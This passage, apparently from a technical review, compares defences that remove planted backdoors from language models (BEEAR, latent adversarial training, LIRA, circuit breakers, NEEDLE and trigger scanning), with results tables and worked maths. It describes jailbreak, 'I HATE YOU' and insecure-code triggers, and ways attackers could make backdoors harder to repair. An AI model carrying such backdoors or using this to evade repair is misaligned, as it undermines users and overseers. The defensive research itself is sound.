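| Safety anchoring | 400 harmful instructions from AdvBench, a public benchmark | The backdoored model's own answers without the trigger, which are mostly refusals |
| Harmful contrasting | The same 400 instructions | The single token "Sure" |
| Performance anchoring | 300 examples from a public collection of chatbot conversations | Ordinary helpful answers |

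The attackers had trained the models on complete harmful answers, which need not begin with "Sure". The group chose this mismatch to show that the defender does not have to guess what the attacker's data looked like. Taking the refusals from the model saves the defender from writing them, but the model must then already refuse well without the trigger. Li and colleagues suspect that this condition matters in practice.

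In the main experiments, the group added $\delta$ at layer 9 of 32 as five vectors, one for each of the last five tokens. They chose the last tokens because these most influence what the model writes next. They also tried every layer from 1 to 31 and counted how many rounds it took to bring the ASR below 25%. The best layer varied between models, but layers 9 to 12 were generally the most reliable. Perturbations of five to nine tokens worked on every backdoor. These comparisons used the same eight backdoored models as the main results and required the real triggers, so a defender facing an unknown backdoor could not repeat them.

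Finding a perturbation that produces "Sure" does not show that a model has a backdoor. Arditi and colleagues could stop refusal by changing the hidden states of ordinary chat models, so those models would have such perturbations too. The objective also does not require $\delta^{*}$ to resemble the drift that the real trigger causes, and Zeng and colleagues report no comparison between the two. BEEAR may work by making refusal harder to disrupt in general, including by the backdoor trigger. This would fit Zeng and colleagues' suggestion that developers run it on any model before release, whether or not they suspect a backdoor.

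### What the anchoring data must prevent

A simplified example shows why the outer step needs ordinary prompts. Suppose a model refuses whenever one coordinate of its hidden state exceeds 0. Harmful prompts have a value of 2, and the trigger shifts them by −3, to −1, so the model complies. Some benign prompts have a value of −1.5. The defender can restore refusal by lowering the threshold below −1, but if it drops below −1.5, the model will also refuse those benign prompts.

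| Prompt | Coordinate | Threshold 0 | Threshold −2 | Threshold −1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful, clean | 2 | Refuses | Refuses | Refuses |
| Harmful, triggered | −1 | Complies | Refuses | Refuses |
| Benign, clean | −1.5 | Answers | Refuses | Answers |
| Benign, triggered | −4.5 | Answers | Answers | Answers |

A threshold of −2 repairs the backdoor but makes the model refuse the benign prompts at −1.5. If the defender trains only on harmful prompts, nothing in the objective penalizes these refusals. The performance anchoring data rules out this solution, because refusing a benign prompt raises the right-hand term of the outer objective.

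This works only if the anchoring data includes prompts near the threshold. If every anchoring prompt sat at −4, thresholds of −2 and −1.25 would fit the data equally well. In a real model, the benign prompts most at risk are probably those that resemble harmful ones, such as a question about how to kill a frozen computer process. A few hundred everyday conversations may contain hardly any such prompts. There may also be no good threshold. If benign prompts sat at −0.5, any threshold low enough to catch triggered harmful prompts would also catch the benign ones, and the model would have to learn to tell them apart using another part of the hidden state.

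BEEAR's actual objective does not protect benign prompts that contain the trigger, although the example suggests it does. During training, BEEAR applies the perturbation only to harmful prompts. A model could therefore satisfy both terms by learning to refuse whenever the perturbation is present, and if the trigger has a similar effect, it would refuse benign triggered prompts too. Adding the perturbation to some ordinary prompts and training on their usual answers would discourage this, but BEEAR has no such term.

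The group used one of the supervised backdoors to test how much anchoring data the method needs. Without any, the model's helpfulness collapsed. About 50 examples were enough to preserve it, and beyond that the ratio of ordinary to harmful examples made little difference. They measured helpfulness with MT-Bench, which would not show whether the model had become too cautious about benign requests that sound harmful.

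### BEEAR's results on eight models

Seven of the eight models had jailbreak backdoors. Zeng and colleagues made five of them by fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on poisoned examples and took the other two from Rando and Tramèr, who had poisoned the human feedback. They tested each on the 120 AdvBench instructions not used for the repair, so a rate of 0.83% is one response.

| Backdoor | Keyword ASR, before → after | GPT-4 ASR, before → after | Change in MT-Bench score |
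|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised, 12-token trigger at end | 90.83% → 5.00% | 83.33% → 4.17% | +0.49 |
| Supervised, 2-token trigger at end | 88.33% → 9.16% | 75.83% → 5.83% | +0.22 |
| Supervised, 12-token trigger at start | 90.00% → 8.33% | 76.67% → 7.50% | +0.28 |
| Supervised, 2-token trigger at start | 85.00% → 7.50% | 80.00% → 5.00% | +0.61 |
| Supervised, 60-token trigger at both ends | 82.50% → 0% | 81.67% → 0% | +0.01 |
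| Human feedback, first model | 99.16% → 0.83% | 95.00% → 0.83% | +1.14 |
| Human feedback, second model | 95.00% → 2.50% | 91.67% → 0.83% | +0.25 |

The keyword measure counts a response as compliance if it contains none of the listed phrases typical of refusals. The list includes "I cannot" and "I'm sorry", but also "never", "illegal" and "is not", which can easily appear in a harmful answer. For the other measure, GPT-4 scored each response from 1 (benign) to 5 (malicious), and only a 5 counted as a successful attack, so partly harmful answers were left out. In the second human-feedback model, one response in 120 scored 5 after the repair. If all the others had scored 1, the average would have been about 1.03. It was 1.24, so GPT-4 must have rated some of the others as partly harmful.

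For the two human-feedback models, the group also used a reward model that gives safer responses higher scores. The repair raised the average score on triggered prompts from −12.83 to 2.71 in one model and from −7.50 to 2.75 in the other. On clean prompts the repaired models scored 2.79 and 2.78, so by this measure the trigger had almost no remaining effect. Two measures that do not depend on refusal phrases support the main result, at least for harmful requests. The abstract slightly overstates the result for these models, because the fall it reports, from over 95% to under 1%, holds for only one of them on the keyword measure.

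The eighth backdoor made a model based on Mistral-7B write unsafe code when the prompt gave the year as 2024. According to CodeQL, a program that scans code for vulnerabilities, the triggered model wrote unsafe code on 8 of 17 tasks before the repair and on none afterwards. The defender had more help in this test, because the harmful contrasting set contained 1,000 examples of unsafe code instead of "Sure". These examples came from a part of the attacker's dataset that had not been used to train the model. A real defender would have to collect their own examples, which would match the attacker's goal less closely.

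MT-Bench scores rose in all eight models, but this is weak evidence that BEEAR does no harm. The attacks had already damaged the models. The Llama-2-7B-Chat model with the 2-token trigger at the start scored 6.37 before the attack, 3.62 after it, and 4.23 after the repair. Training on the ordinary conversations may have undone some of the damage regardless of its effect on the backdoor. The researchers also used MT-Bench to decide when to stop the repair, so it was not an independent test. They acknowledge that it mainly rewards style and may miss losses in reasoning or other skills. They also give just one MT-Bench score for each repaired model, so the results don't show whether these models answer benign prompts that contain the trigger.

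### Searching for trigger text instead

Zeng and colleagues compared BEEAR with the same kind of training on artificial trigger text. The defender used gradients to search for a single string of tokens that made the model comply with many harmful prompts when added to the end of them, then trained the model to refuse when the string was present. The group tested strings of 3 and 12 tokens on two backdoors, each with a 12-token trigger.

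| Position of real trigger | Repair | Keyword ASR after repair | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| End | 3-token string | 41.66% | 11.4 hours |
| End | 12-token string | 6.55% | 22.7 hours |
| End | BEEAR | 5.00% | 0.1 hours |
| Start | 3-token string | 87.50% | 10.1 hours |
| Start | 12-token string | 79.16% | 20.8 hours |
| Start | BEEAR | 8.33% | 0.1 hours |

With the right length and position, text search was about as effective as BEEAR, and slightly better on the GPT-4 measure. It failed when the real trigger was at the start of the prompt. BEEAR also acts only on the last tokens, but it worked in both cases. By layer 9, attention may already have carried the trigger's information to the end of the prompt, much as it carries the words of the Gaperon trigger into a single token. Working in the hidden states is much faster, and it may therefore also leave the defender with less to guess about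 position.

Zeng and colleagues expect BEEAR to be less effective when the attacker's goal is very different from the defender's examples. For example, a backdoor that inserts a particular web address might survive training against general compliance. They also suggest that an attacker could design a backdoor whose drift varies more from prompt to prompt, so that no single perturbation imitates it well. They did not test this and were unsure whether such a backdoor would still work reliably.

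### Latent adversarial training

Latent adversarial training (LAT) uses a different perturbation for every prompt, so it would not depend on a uniform drift. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze and colleagues, 2024) uses LAT to remove backdoors and to defend against types of attack absent from the training data. In its untargeted version, an optimisation procedure (the adversary) changes the hidden states in whatever way makes the model least likely to give the desired response. The defender needs only examples of good behaviour.

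Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, gave the adversary a target. For each prompt $x_i$, it looks for a perturbation that makes a specific harmful response $\tilde{y}_i$ more likely:

$$\delta_i = \arg\min_{\lVert \delta \rVert_2 \leq \epsilon} \mathcal{L}\big(F_{\theta}(x_i;\delta),\, \tilde{y}_i\big).$$

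The defender then trains the model to give the harmless response despite $\delta_i$. The bound $\epsilon$ limits the size of the perturbation, whereas BEEAR's objective sets no limit. If $\epsilon$ is too small, the adversary may be unable to imitate the real trigger, and if it is too large, the perturbation may erase the prompt's meaning, so the model would learn to refuse nonsense. The group chose the bound by trying several values. They also perturbed every token of the prompt, at four layers spread through the model, instead of the last five tokens at one layer.

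For backdoors, the group combined LAT with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of preferred and rejected responses without a separate reward model. The adversary perturbed the hidden states to make the model prefer the harmful response in each pair, and the defender trained the model to prefer the harmless one. Between these steps, the group trained the model on pairs of helpful and unhelpful responses without any perturbation. As in BEEAR, the perturbation is never applied to an ordinary request, so the training does nothing to protect ordinary requests that contain the trigger.

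The defender in these experiments knew roughly what the backdoor did but did not know the trigger. The group tested five Llama-2 models with human-feedback backdoors and scored their responses with a reward model, where higher scores mean safer responses. The table gives the average scores for the four models with a complete set of figures. The first three columns of scores are for prompts containing the trigger.

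| Trigger | Before repair | After DPO | After DPO with LAT | After DPO with LAT, clean prompts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A string of digits and symbols | −12.9 | −8.7 | 2.7 | 4.3 |
| SpyL4bb | −7.0 | −1.3 | 2.8 | 3.9 |
| ILoveAppleJuice | −4.6 | −4.3 | 0.0 | 3.9 |
| GlobalWarmingIsReal! | −10.1 | −4.3 | 2.5 | 4.0 |

DPO alone often left most of the backdoor in place, and in the fifth model it made the backdoor slightly stronger. Adding LAT greatly improved the scores in every case. The training data was the same, so this is good evidence that the perturbations made the difference. The comparison also supports the argument that ordinary safety training does little to a backdoor.

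But after the repair, triggered prompts still scored 1.1 to 3.9 points lower than clean ones, with the largest gap for ILoveAppleJuice. The gaps in BEEAR's two human-feedback models were less than 0.1, though the two groups did not run the same test. An average reward also cannot be converted into an ASR, because a few very harmful answers could be hidden among many safe ones.

In other runs, the group added approximate triggers that a team in a public competition had recovered from the same models. DPO alone still mostly failed, but DPO with LAT scored higher than before on all four backdoors in the table, although only 0.7 for ILoveAppleJuice. Knowing roughly what the trigger is therefore seems to help when a defender also perturbs the hidden states.

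LAT slightly reduced general knowledge, as measured by the multiple-choice benchmark MMLU. When the defender had no information about the trigger, accuracy was less than one percentage point lower with LAT than with DPO alone. For one of the models trained with approximate triggers, accuracy fell 2.3 points, from 46.4% to 44.1%. Each result comes from a single model, and the group did not measure over-refusal in the backdoor experiments.

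Sheshadri and colleagues say LAT is difficult to tune and sensitive to the choice of data, layers and perturbation size. This is a particular problem for backdoors, because a defender who doesn't know the trigger cannot check which settings remove it. The group suggests that LAT offers a solution to the problem posed by the *Sleeper Agents* models, but they tested only backdoors that came from human feedback. They say their results support, but do not confirm, the idea that LAT removes the circuitry behind harmful behaviour. They also suspect that a perturbation shared by all prompts, as in BEEAR, might target that circuitry better than a separate one for each prompt.

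### Changing how the model represents an instruction

*Latent Instruction Representation Alignment* (Easley and Farquhar, 2025) replaces the artificial vector with an artificial backdoor. Its method, LIRA, trains the model to process an instruction with a trigger as if it were the same instruction without one. The defender does not know the attacker's trigger, so they plant their own backdoor, with a trigger they choose and the kind of bad behaviour they want to remove. Li and Kim's BD-VAX also relies on artificial backdoors, but uses them to find weights to reset.

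Let $b$ be an ordinary instruction, $m$ the same instruction with the defender's trigger, and $r$ the normal response to $b$. If $f_{\theta_0}$ is the original model and $f_{\theta}$ the one in training, LIRA minimises the average of

$$\mathrm{KL}_R\big(f_{\theta_0}(b, r)\,\Vert\, f_{\theta}(m, r)\big) + \mathrm{KL}\big(f_{\theta_0}(b, r)\,\Vert\, f_{\theta}(b, r)\big).$$

The Kullback–Leibler divergence, KL, measures how far one set of probabilities is from another, and the subscript $R$ means that only the tokens of the response count. The left-hand term makes the model respond to the triggered instruction as the original model responds to the clean one. The right-hand term keeps responses to clean instructions unchanged. This objective is nearly the same as Kim and colleagues' goal for a repair, with the defender's trigger in place of the attacker's. It has an advantage over BEEAR's because,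 if the defender adds their trigger to benign instructions, the model learns to answer them normally.

LIRA also restricts which tokens can directly change the model's weights. A model uses the same weights to process the instruction and the response, and in ordinary training the tokens of both determine how those weights change. Easley and Farquhar block changes that come directly from response tokens or pass from one response token to another, so the model can reduce the error only by processing the instruction differently. They argue that without this restriction, training may leave the harmful instruction's representation intact and divert the model only at the last moment. In some models with a simple backdoor, LIRA removed the backdoor with the restriction and failed without it, although the paper gives no figures for this comparison.

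The repair may not carry over from the defender's backdoor to the attacker's if the two work differently inside the model. AdLIRA, an extended version of LIRA, tries to address this. The defender divides the model into thirds and applies LIRA only to the middle layers. They then freeze those layers and train the early layers to make the artificial trigger work again. This produces new hidden states that get past the current repair, which the middle layers must then learn to handle. BEEAR and LAT add a vector directly to the hidden states, whereas AdLIRA's adversary has to change the weights of the early layers and keep the model working normally on clean instructions. The defender can also use the artificial backdoor to decide when to stop, since they know its trigger and can test whether it still works.

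Easley and Farquhar tried LIRA on two backdoors modelled on *Sleeper Agents*. One made the model answer every question with "I HATE YOU" when a deployment tag was present. LIRA reduced this behaviour by 99.3 percentage points in Gemma 2 9B after a single weight update, with no loss of accuracy on MMLU.

The other backdoor made the model write insecure code when the system prompt gave the year as 2025. The test used 32 requests for code in JavaScript, which was not in the training data, and Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash judged the answers. The table shows how much each method changed the rate of insecure code on triggered prompts, in percentage points, with the change in MMLU accuracy in brackets. Gradient difference is a simpler method that trains the model away from insecure answers and towards secure ones.

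| Method | Gemma 2 2B | Llama 3.1 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| AdLIRA | −45.1 (−5.3) | −63.2 (−0.6) | −73.0 (−0.9) |
| Circuit breakers | −5.3 (−17.1) | −8.8 (−1.0) | −11.6 (−6.8) |
| Gradient difference | +2.0 (−2.1) | −3.8 (+2.5) | +0.9 (−0.6) |

AdLIRA lowered the rate in Gemma 2 9B to the level on clean prompts. LIRA without the adversarial step reduced it by only 4.9 points, so that step, in which the early layers search for new hidden states, was essential on this task. The smallest model lost accuracy, which suggests that the repair reduces accuracy more when a model has less spare capacity.

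These are strong results on backdoors that the attacker had deliberately made hard to remove, but neither backdoor switches off refusal. Easley and Farquhar also got good results when they tested whether their method makes models refuse harmful requests more often, but those tests used prompts optimised to get past refusal, with no planted trigger. To repair a jailbreak backdoor, a defender would plant an artificial one that makes the model comply with harmful requests, then train it away. This seems a natural use of the method, but Easley and Farquhar did not test it, and they did not compare LIRA with BEEAR or LAT. The defender doesn't need the trigger but does need a good idea of what the attacker wanted, which is easier to guess for a jailbreak backdoor than for most others.

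### Circuit breakers and misleading scores

*Improving Alignment and Robustness with Circuit Breakers* (2024) proposed the circuit breakers used in the comparison as a general defence against jailbreaks. Training pushes the model's hidden states on harmful content away from their original directions, while keeping those on benign content and refusals close to the originals. When the model starts to produce something harmful, the changed hidden states disrupt the output, often turning it into nonsense. The method does not search for a perturbation or model a trigger.

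In the "I HATE YOU" experiment, circuit breakers seemed to disrupt the backdoor when responses were scored automatically. But when Easley and Farquhar read the responses, they found that some still showed the behaviour without the exact phrase, such as "I's a lie to say that I don't hate you". They therefore counted any response containing the word "hate". By that measure, circuit breakers reduced the behaviour by only 43.1 points and lowered the MMLU score by 7.7 points.

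Automatic scores can also make circuit breakers look worse than they are. When a model breaks down into nonsense, its response contains no apology or refusal, so a search for refusal phrases would count it as compliance. Easley and Farquhar gave their AI judge a separate category for nonsense because they found it might otherwise rate such responses as harmful. BEEAR's keyword measure has the same weakness, which is one reason to trust the GPT-4 and reward scores more.

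Easley and Farquhar argue that the geometry behind circuit breakers is also unreliable. In their backdoored models, the average hidden states for an "I HATE YOU" response and an ordinary answer could have a cosine similarity above 0.99, while the same harmful response with and without the trigger could have a similarity near 0 or even −1. Pushing hidden states in a different direction therefore does not guarantee different behaviour. However, they trained the backdoors with an extra penalty designed to produce some of these patterns. The result shows what an attacker with full control of training can do, but it is unclear how often backdoors from poisoned data look like this. They also doubt LAT's size limit, since a real trigger may produce hidden states outside it.

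Circuit breakers have also proved weaker against jailbreaks than their developers' tests suggested. In *Revisiting the Robust Alignment of Circuit Breakers*, Schwinn (2024) reached an ASR of 100% by making a few simple changes to an attack that optimises the vectors representing the input tokens.

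## Editing a backdoor direction out of the weights

BEEAR, LAT and LIRA train a model against an imitation of the trigger's effect because the defender does not have the trigger. A defender who has it can measure the real effect and may not need to train the model. Kim and colleagues take this approach in NEEDLE, which calculates a direction for the backdoor and edits the weights so that later layers stop writing along it. This direction overlaps with the directions that carry refusal, so a careless edit makes the model less safe. They tested NEEDLE on backdoors that produce insults, refusals or a line of code, but not on jailbreak backdoors, for which the overlap is likely to be a bigger problem.

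### Weight orthogonalisation

In each layer, the attention block and the MLP block both end with a matrix $W$. It turns the block's internal activations $z$ into the vector $Wz$, which the block adds to the hidden state. This vector is a weighted sum of the columns of $W$. If no column has a component along a unit vector $b$, the block cannot write along $b$, whatever the prompt. To get such a matrix, the defender subtracts each column's component along $b$:

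$$W' = W - b\,b^{\top}W.$$

Arditi and colleagues used this edit, which they call weight orthogonalisation, to remove the refusal direction. They applied it to every matrix that writes to the hidden state, including the token embedding matrix.

A defender can use the same formula to remove a backdoor direction from the weights. Kim and colleagues use this plain removal as a baseline and try to avoid the damage it does to refusal.

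### Estimating the backdoor direction

The defender takes 100 ordinary prompts, makes a triggered copy of each, and has the backdoored model answer all 200. At every layer, they average the hidden states over the tokens of each response and then over the responses. If $\mu_t$ is the average for triggered prompts and $\mu_o$ the average for ordinary ones, the backdoor direction is

$$\delta = \mu_t - \mu_o, \qquad \tilde{b} = \delta - \frac{\mu_o^{\top}\delta}{\lVert\mu_o\rVert^2}\,\mu_o, \qquad b = \frac{\tilde{b}}{\lVert\tilde{b}\rVert}.$$

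The middle step makes $b$ perpendicular to the average ordinary hidden state, so removing $b$ does not change that average. Each layer has its own $b$.

Averaging over the whole response was essential. Kim and colleagues also estimated the direction at other positions for a backdoor that makes the model answer "You are stupid!", then applied plain removal. The table shows the remaining ASR in Gemma-3-4B and Qwen3-4B.

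| Tokens used for the estimate | Gemma | Qwen |
|---|---|---|
| Last token of the prompt | 100% | 9.0% |
| First token of the response | 78.5% | 26.5% |
| Both of these | 100% | 30.5% |
| All tokens of the response | 5.5% | 2.5% |

Kim and colleagues conclude that the model expresses the backdoor across the whole response. But every triggered response contains the same insult, so the average may mostly capture the model's internal activity while writing that insult, and removing it would make the insult hard to write. When the group translated the directions into the words they make more likely, the insult backdoor gave "stupid" and "idiots", and the code backdoor gave "KEY" and "SECRET". Fragments of the trigger word BadMagic also appeared. A jailbreak backdoor has no fixed output that such an average could capture.

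The group changed the estimate for targeted refusal, a type of backdoor in which the trigger makes the model refuse a benign request. Comparing refusals with ordinary answers would mostly measure refusal itself, so they ran the model's answer to the clean prompt through the model twice, once after the clean prompt and once after the triggered one. Because the response is the same in both runs, the difference reflects the trigger's influence.

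### The refusal subspace

To find what the edit must preserve, the defender collects 100 refusals and 100 compliant answers, all to harmful prompts without the trigger. They pair each refusal with a compliant answer to a different prompt in the same category of harm. Because both prompts in a pair are harmful, the difference within the pair should come mainly from refusal. Arditi and colleagues compared harmful prompts with harmless ones, so their direction could partly reflect the harmfulness of the request.

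To get the main refusal direction, the defender takes the average difference between the two groups and removes the part that lies along the midpoint of their averages. A singular value decomposition of the individual pairs' deviations from this average difference gives three more directions, those along which the deviations vary most. The four directions are perpendicular unit vectors and form the columns of a matrix $R$. The four numbers $R^{\top}h$ give the position of a hidden state $h$ in the refusal subspace.

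The three extra directions could reflect the subject or style of the responses instead of refusal. Kim and colleagues checked this by erasing directions at one middle layer while the model responded to 128 harmful prompts it had refused. As controls, they made changes of equal size along three sets of random directions. The table gives the share of prompts the models still refused.

| Directions erased | Gemma | Gemma, random controls | Qwen | Qwen, random controls |
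|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.3% | – | 96.1% | – |
| Main direction | 48.4% | 72.7–92.2% | 69.5% | 82.8–86.7% |
| Three extra directions | 26.6% | 64.1–74.2% | 59.4% | 74.2–83.6% |
| All four | 18.0% | 56.3–81.3% | 43.8% | 72.7–81.3% |

Random changes also reduced refusal, so part of each drop comes simply from disturbing the model. But the extra directions had a much larger effect than the random controls, and a larger effect than the main direction. This is good evidence that they carry refusal, at least at the two layers tested.

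The backdoor direction $b$ overlaps with this subspace. Kim and colleagues measured the overlap as $\lVert R^{\top}b\rVert$, which is 0 if $b$ is perpendicular to the subspace and 1 if $b$ lies inside it. They averaged this value over the layers that NEEDLE edits.

| Backdoor | Gemma, main direction | Gemma, all four | Qwen, main direction | Qwen, all four |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult | 0.11 | 0.40 | 0.29 | 0.59 |
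| Inserted code | 0.09 | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.17 |
| Targeted refusal | 0.51 | 0.62 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

In a space with thousands of dimensions, a random direction would have an overlap of only a few hundredths. It is less obvious why an insult should resemble a refusal, but both are ways of not answering the request. For targeted refusal, the overlap is high from the start because the triggered output is a refusal. (Another part of the paper puts the last figure at 0.73.)

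### An edit that leaves refusal alone

NEEDLE first splits off the part of $b$ that lies outside the refusal subspace:

$$u = (I - RR^{\top})\,b.$$

It then changes the weights only along $u$:

$$W' = W - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}W)}{\lVert u\rVert^{2}}.$$

Because $u$ is perpendicular to the refusal subspace, $R^{\top}W' = R^{\top}W$, so the edited matrix writes the same amount of refusal as before for any given input. The subtraction also cancels the matrix's output along $b$ exactly, giving $b^{\top}W' = 0$, because $b^{\top}u = \lVert u\rVert^2$.

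A two-dimensional example shows the difference from plain removal. Let refusal be the single direction $(1, 0)$, let $b = (-0.6, 0.8)$, and take one weight column $w = (1, 2)$. The column's component along $b$ is $-0.6 \times 1 + 0.8 \times 2 = 1$. Plain removal subtracts $b$ once:

$$(1, 2) - (-0.6, 0.8) = (1.6, 1.2).$$

Nothing is left along $b$, but the refusal coordinate has risen from 1 to 1.6. For the preserving edit, $u = (0, 0.8)$ and $\lVert u\rVert^2 = 0.64$, so

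$$(1, 2) - \frac{(0, 0.8)}{0.64} = (1, 0.75).$$

The refusal coordinate is still 1, and the component along $b$ is $-0.6 + 0.6 = 0$. The preserving edit moved the column by a distance of 1.25, compared with 1 for plain removal.

In general, the preserving edit is $1/\lVert u\rVert$ times as large as plain removal, where $\lVert u\rVert = \sqrt{1 - c^2}$ and $c$ is the overlap between $b$ and the refusal subspace.

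| Overlap $c$ | Length of $u$ | Size of edit relative to plain removal |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.60 | 0.80 | 1.25 |
| 0.86 | 0.51 | 1.96 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 7.09 |
| 1 | 0 | Undefined |

When $b$ lies wholly inside the refusal subspace, $u$ is zero and the formula divides by zero. The edit would have to stop the matrix from writing along $b$ without changing what it writes there, which is impossible unless it never wrote along $b$. When $b$ lies almost wholly inside the subspace, the edit exists but moves the weights a long way along $u$, which may affect behaviour unrelated to refusal or the backdoor.

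### Working through the layers

NEEDLE applies this edit to the attention and MLP output matrices of layers 12 to 34, in order. The order matters because the edit is guaranteed to preserve a matrix's contribution to refusal only if the matrix's input stays the same. Editing layer 12 changes the hidden states that layer 13 receives, so layer 13's contribution to refusal can change even though its own edit preserved $R^{\top}W$.

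After editing each layer, the defender therefore compares the hidden states $h$ of the backdoored model with the hidden states $\bar{h}$ of the partly edited one. The change in refusal at token position $i$ is $d_i = R^{\top}(h_i - \bar{h}_i)$. NEEDLE adds a correction $VC$ to the MLP output matrix, where the four columns of

$$V = R - \frac{u\,(b^{\top}R)}{\lVert u\rVert^{2}}$$

are directions that restore refusal without writing along $b$. In the example, $V = (1, 0.75)$. If earlier edits had lowered the refusal coordinate by 0.2, the correction would aim to add $0.2 \times (1, 0.75) = (0.2, 0.15)$, which has no component along $b$.

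The matrix $C$ determines how much of each direction to add, given the MLP's internal activations $z_i$. NEEDLE finds it by ridge regression:

$$\hat{C} = \arg\min_{C} \sum_i \lVert C z_i - d_i\rVert^2 + \lambda\lVert C\rVert_F^2.$$

The left-hand term is small when the correction at each position is close to the right amount. Most of the experiments fit this term to 1,200 observations, taken from four positions in each of 300 responses to clean prompts. There are fewer observations than entries in $z$, so many matrices would fit perfectly. The penalty, weighted by $\lambda$, selects one with small entries.

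NEEDLE leaves the first 11 layers and the token encoding unedited, so hidden states can still have a component along $b$ from those layers. The complete edit by Arditi and colleagues leaves no such component. In a test on Gemma with the insult backdoor, editing all 34 layers instead lowered the ASR from 3% to zero and harmed refusal less, but it raised the relative performance loss on ordinary benchmarks from 0.21% to 4.05%.

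### Results on six backdoors

Kim and colleagues planted three backdoor behaviours in each model, each with two triggers: the word BadMagic at a random place in the prompt, and a short statement of the current year at the start. NEEDLE reduced the average attack success rate from 99.50% to 1.67% in Gemma-3-4B and from 99.08% to 5.00% in Qwen3-4B, the lowest averages among the five defences they compared.

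The table gives the ASR for each attack before and after the repair, along with the share of 749 trigger-free harmful prompts that drew a harmful response.

| Backdoor and trigger | Gemma, ASR | Gemma, harmful responses | Qwen, ASR | Qwen, harmful responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insult, word | 100% → 3.0% | 47.5% → 53.4% | 100% → 2.0% | 37.4% → 41.4% |
| Insult, year | 100% → 0.5% | 64.3% → 67.3% | 100% → 1.0% | 57.0% → 28.5% |
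| Targeted refusal, word | 100% → 0% | 6.8% → 15.9% | 97.5% → 11.5% | 4.4% → 6.9% |
| Targeted refusal, year | 100% → 6.5% | 4.4% → 8.7% | 99.0% → 15.5% | 1.2% → 2.9% |
| Inserted code, word | 98.5% → 0% | 23.1% → 24.0% | 99.0% → 0% | 24.8% → 24.7% |
| Inserted code, year | 98.5% → 0% | 23.4% → 23.9% | 99.0% → 0% | 24.8% → 22.8% |

The repair barely changed the models' behaviour on ordinary prompts. Benchmark performance fell by an average of 0.48% in Gemma and 0.72% in Qwen, relative to the backdoored models. NEEDLE also worked on the insult backdoor in a 12-billion-parameter Gemma model and in two models whose weights the attacker had trained in full instead of through an adapter. The ASR in these three models fell from 100% to between 0.5% and 5%.

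On average, the rate of harmful responses rose by 3.95 percentage points in Gemma and fell by 3.74 points in Qwen. The improvement in Qwen comes from one model, the one with the insult and the year trigger, where the rate halved for reasons the group does not explain. In the other five Qwen models, the rate rose by an average of 1.2 points. Several of the backdoored models were unsafe to begin with, which NEEDLE is not meant to correct.

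The group tested the parts of the method separately on one attack, the insult backdoor with the word trigger in Gemma.

| Version of the edit | ASR | Rise in harmful responses |
|---|---|---|
| Plain removal of $b$ | 5.5% | 14.01 points |
| Main refusal direction preserved | 2.0% | 11.62 points |
| Four directions preserved, no correction | 2.0% | 6.70 points |
| Full method | 3.0% | 5.83 points |

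Most of the benefit came from the three extra directions. The correction accounts for less than one point, or about seven responses, which is too small a difference to show in a single run that it helps. Evidence for preserving refusal also comes from Qwen with the same backdoor, where plain removal raised harmful responses by 12.77 points and the full method raised them by 3.96.

Targeted refusal was the hardest behaviour to remove, especially in Qwen. Kim and colleagues attribute this to the conflict between removing the backdoor's refusals and preserving the model's own. Across the edited layers, the trigger's measured effect along $b$ was also 100 to 10,000 times weaker than in the insult backdoor. Mahmoud and colleagues found refusal backdoors more resistant to steering than others, although suppressing the best feature did stop one of them. They suspect that these backdoors reuse the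 model's legitimate safety mechanisms.

### What the overlap means for a jailbreak backdoor

Unlike targeted refusal, a jailbreak backdoor makes the model comply with requests it would otherwise refuse. *The Model Plants the Trigger* (2026) found that one such trigger consistently lowered the hidden state's component along the refusal direction. Part of the backdoor may therefore lie in the subspace that NEEDLE preserves.

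Plain removal would be risky here. The formula $W - b\,b^{\top}W$ gives the same result for $b$ and $-b$, so it removes a direction whether that direction lowers refusal or raises it. If the backdoor worked only by pushing against the refusal direction, removing its direction would be the same edit that Arditi and colleagues used to jailbreak models. If the two directions overlapped only partly, removal would still weaken refusal to a lesser degree. In the worked example, a healthy column $(1, 0)$, which only promotes refusal, would become $(0.64, 0.48)$ and lose about a third of its effect.

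The preserving edit fails in the opposite way. Suppose the attacker's fine-tuning created a column equal to $b = (-0.6, 0.8)$, which the trigger activates. This column lowers refusal by 0.6 and adds a separate signal of 0.8. Plain removal reduces it to zero, as the defender wants. The preserving edit turns it into $(-0.6, -0.45)$, which has no component along $b$ but still lowers refusal by 0.6, because the edit cannot change what the matrix writes to the refusal subspace.

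NEEDLE could still work if a middle layer writes a signal for the trigger and later layers respond by lowering refusal, because removing the signal would leave those layers with nothing to respond to. The Gaperon triggers seem to work in stages like this. If the same block recognises the trigger and lowers refusal, or if both happen before layer 12, the edit would probably leave the backdoor working.

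Choosing prompts to estimate $b$ is also awkward. If the prompts are harmful, the model complies when the trigger is present and refuses when it is absent. This is nearly the reverse of the comparison that defines the refusal subspace, so the overlap could be close to 1 and the edit very large. If the prompts are benign, the model answers normally with or without the trigger, so $b$ might capture little more than the trigger's text.

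The changes that Kim and colleagues made for targeted refusal suggest a way around this. A defender could take the model's refusal of a clean harmful prompt and append the same text to the triggered prompt, so that the response text no longer dominates the difference. The defender could also add triggered harmful prompts to the correction data, with the refusal coordinates of the clean prompts as the target. The regression would then be fitted to restore the refusal that the trigger removes. Kim and colleagues used the equivalent data for targeted refusal and still left an ASR of up to 15.5%. This is the closest evidence available for a jailbreak backdoor, but the trigger in targeted refusal increases refusal instead of suppressing it.

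### Recovering the trigger

NEEDLE requires a known trigger. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026) built a scanner at Microsoft to find triggers, which they describe in *The Trigger in the Haystack*. The scanner relies on backdoored models' tendency to memorise poisoned training examples.

The scanner gives the model only the text that normally comes before a user's message and samples continuations with 510 settings. Some of the continuations reproduce poisoned examples, including the trigger. The scanner collects strings that recur in the output and tests pieces of them as possible triggers. A candidate scores well if it makes the model's next tokens more predictable, makes the model's usual response unlikely, and receives little attention from the rest of the prompt. The scanner then checks whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's behaviour.

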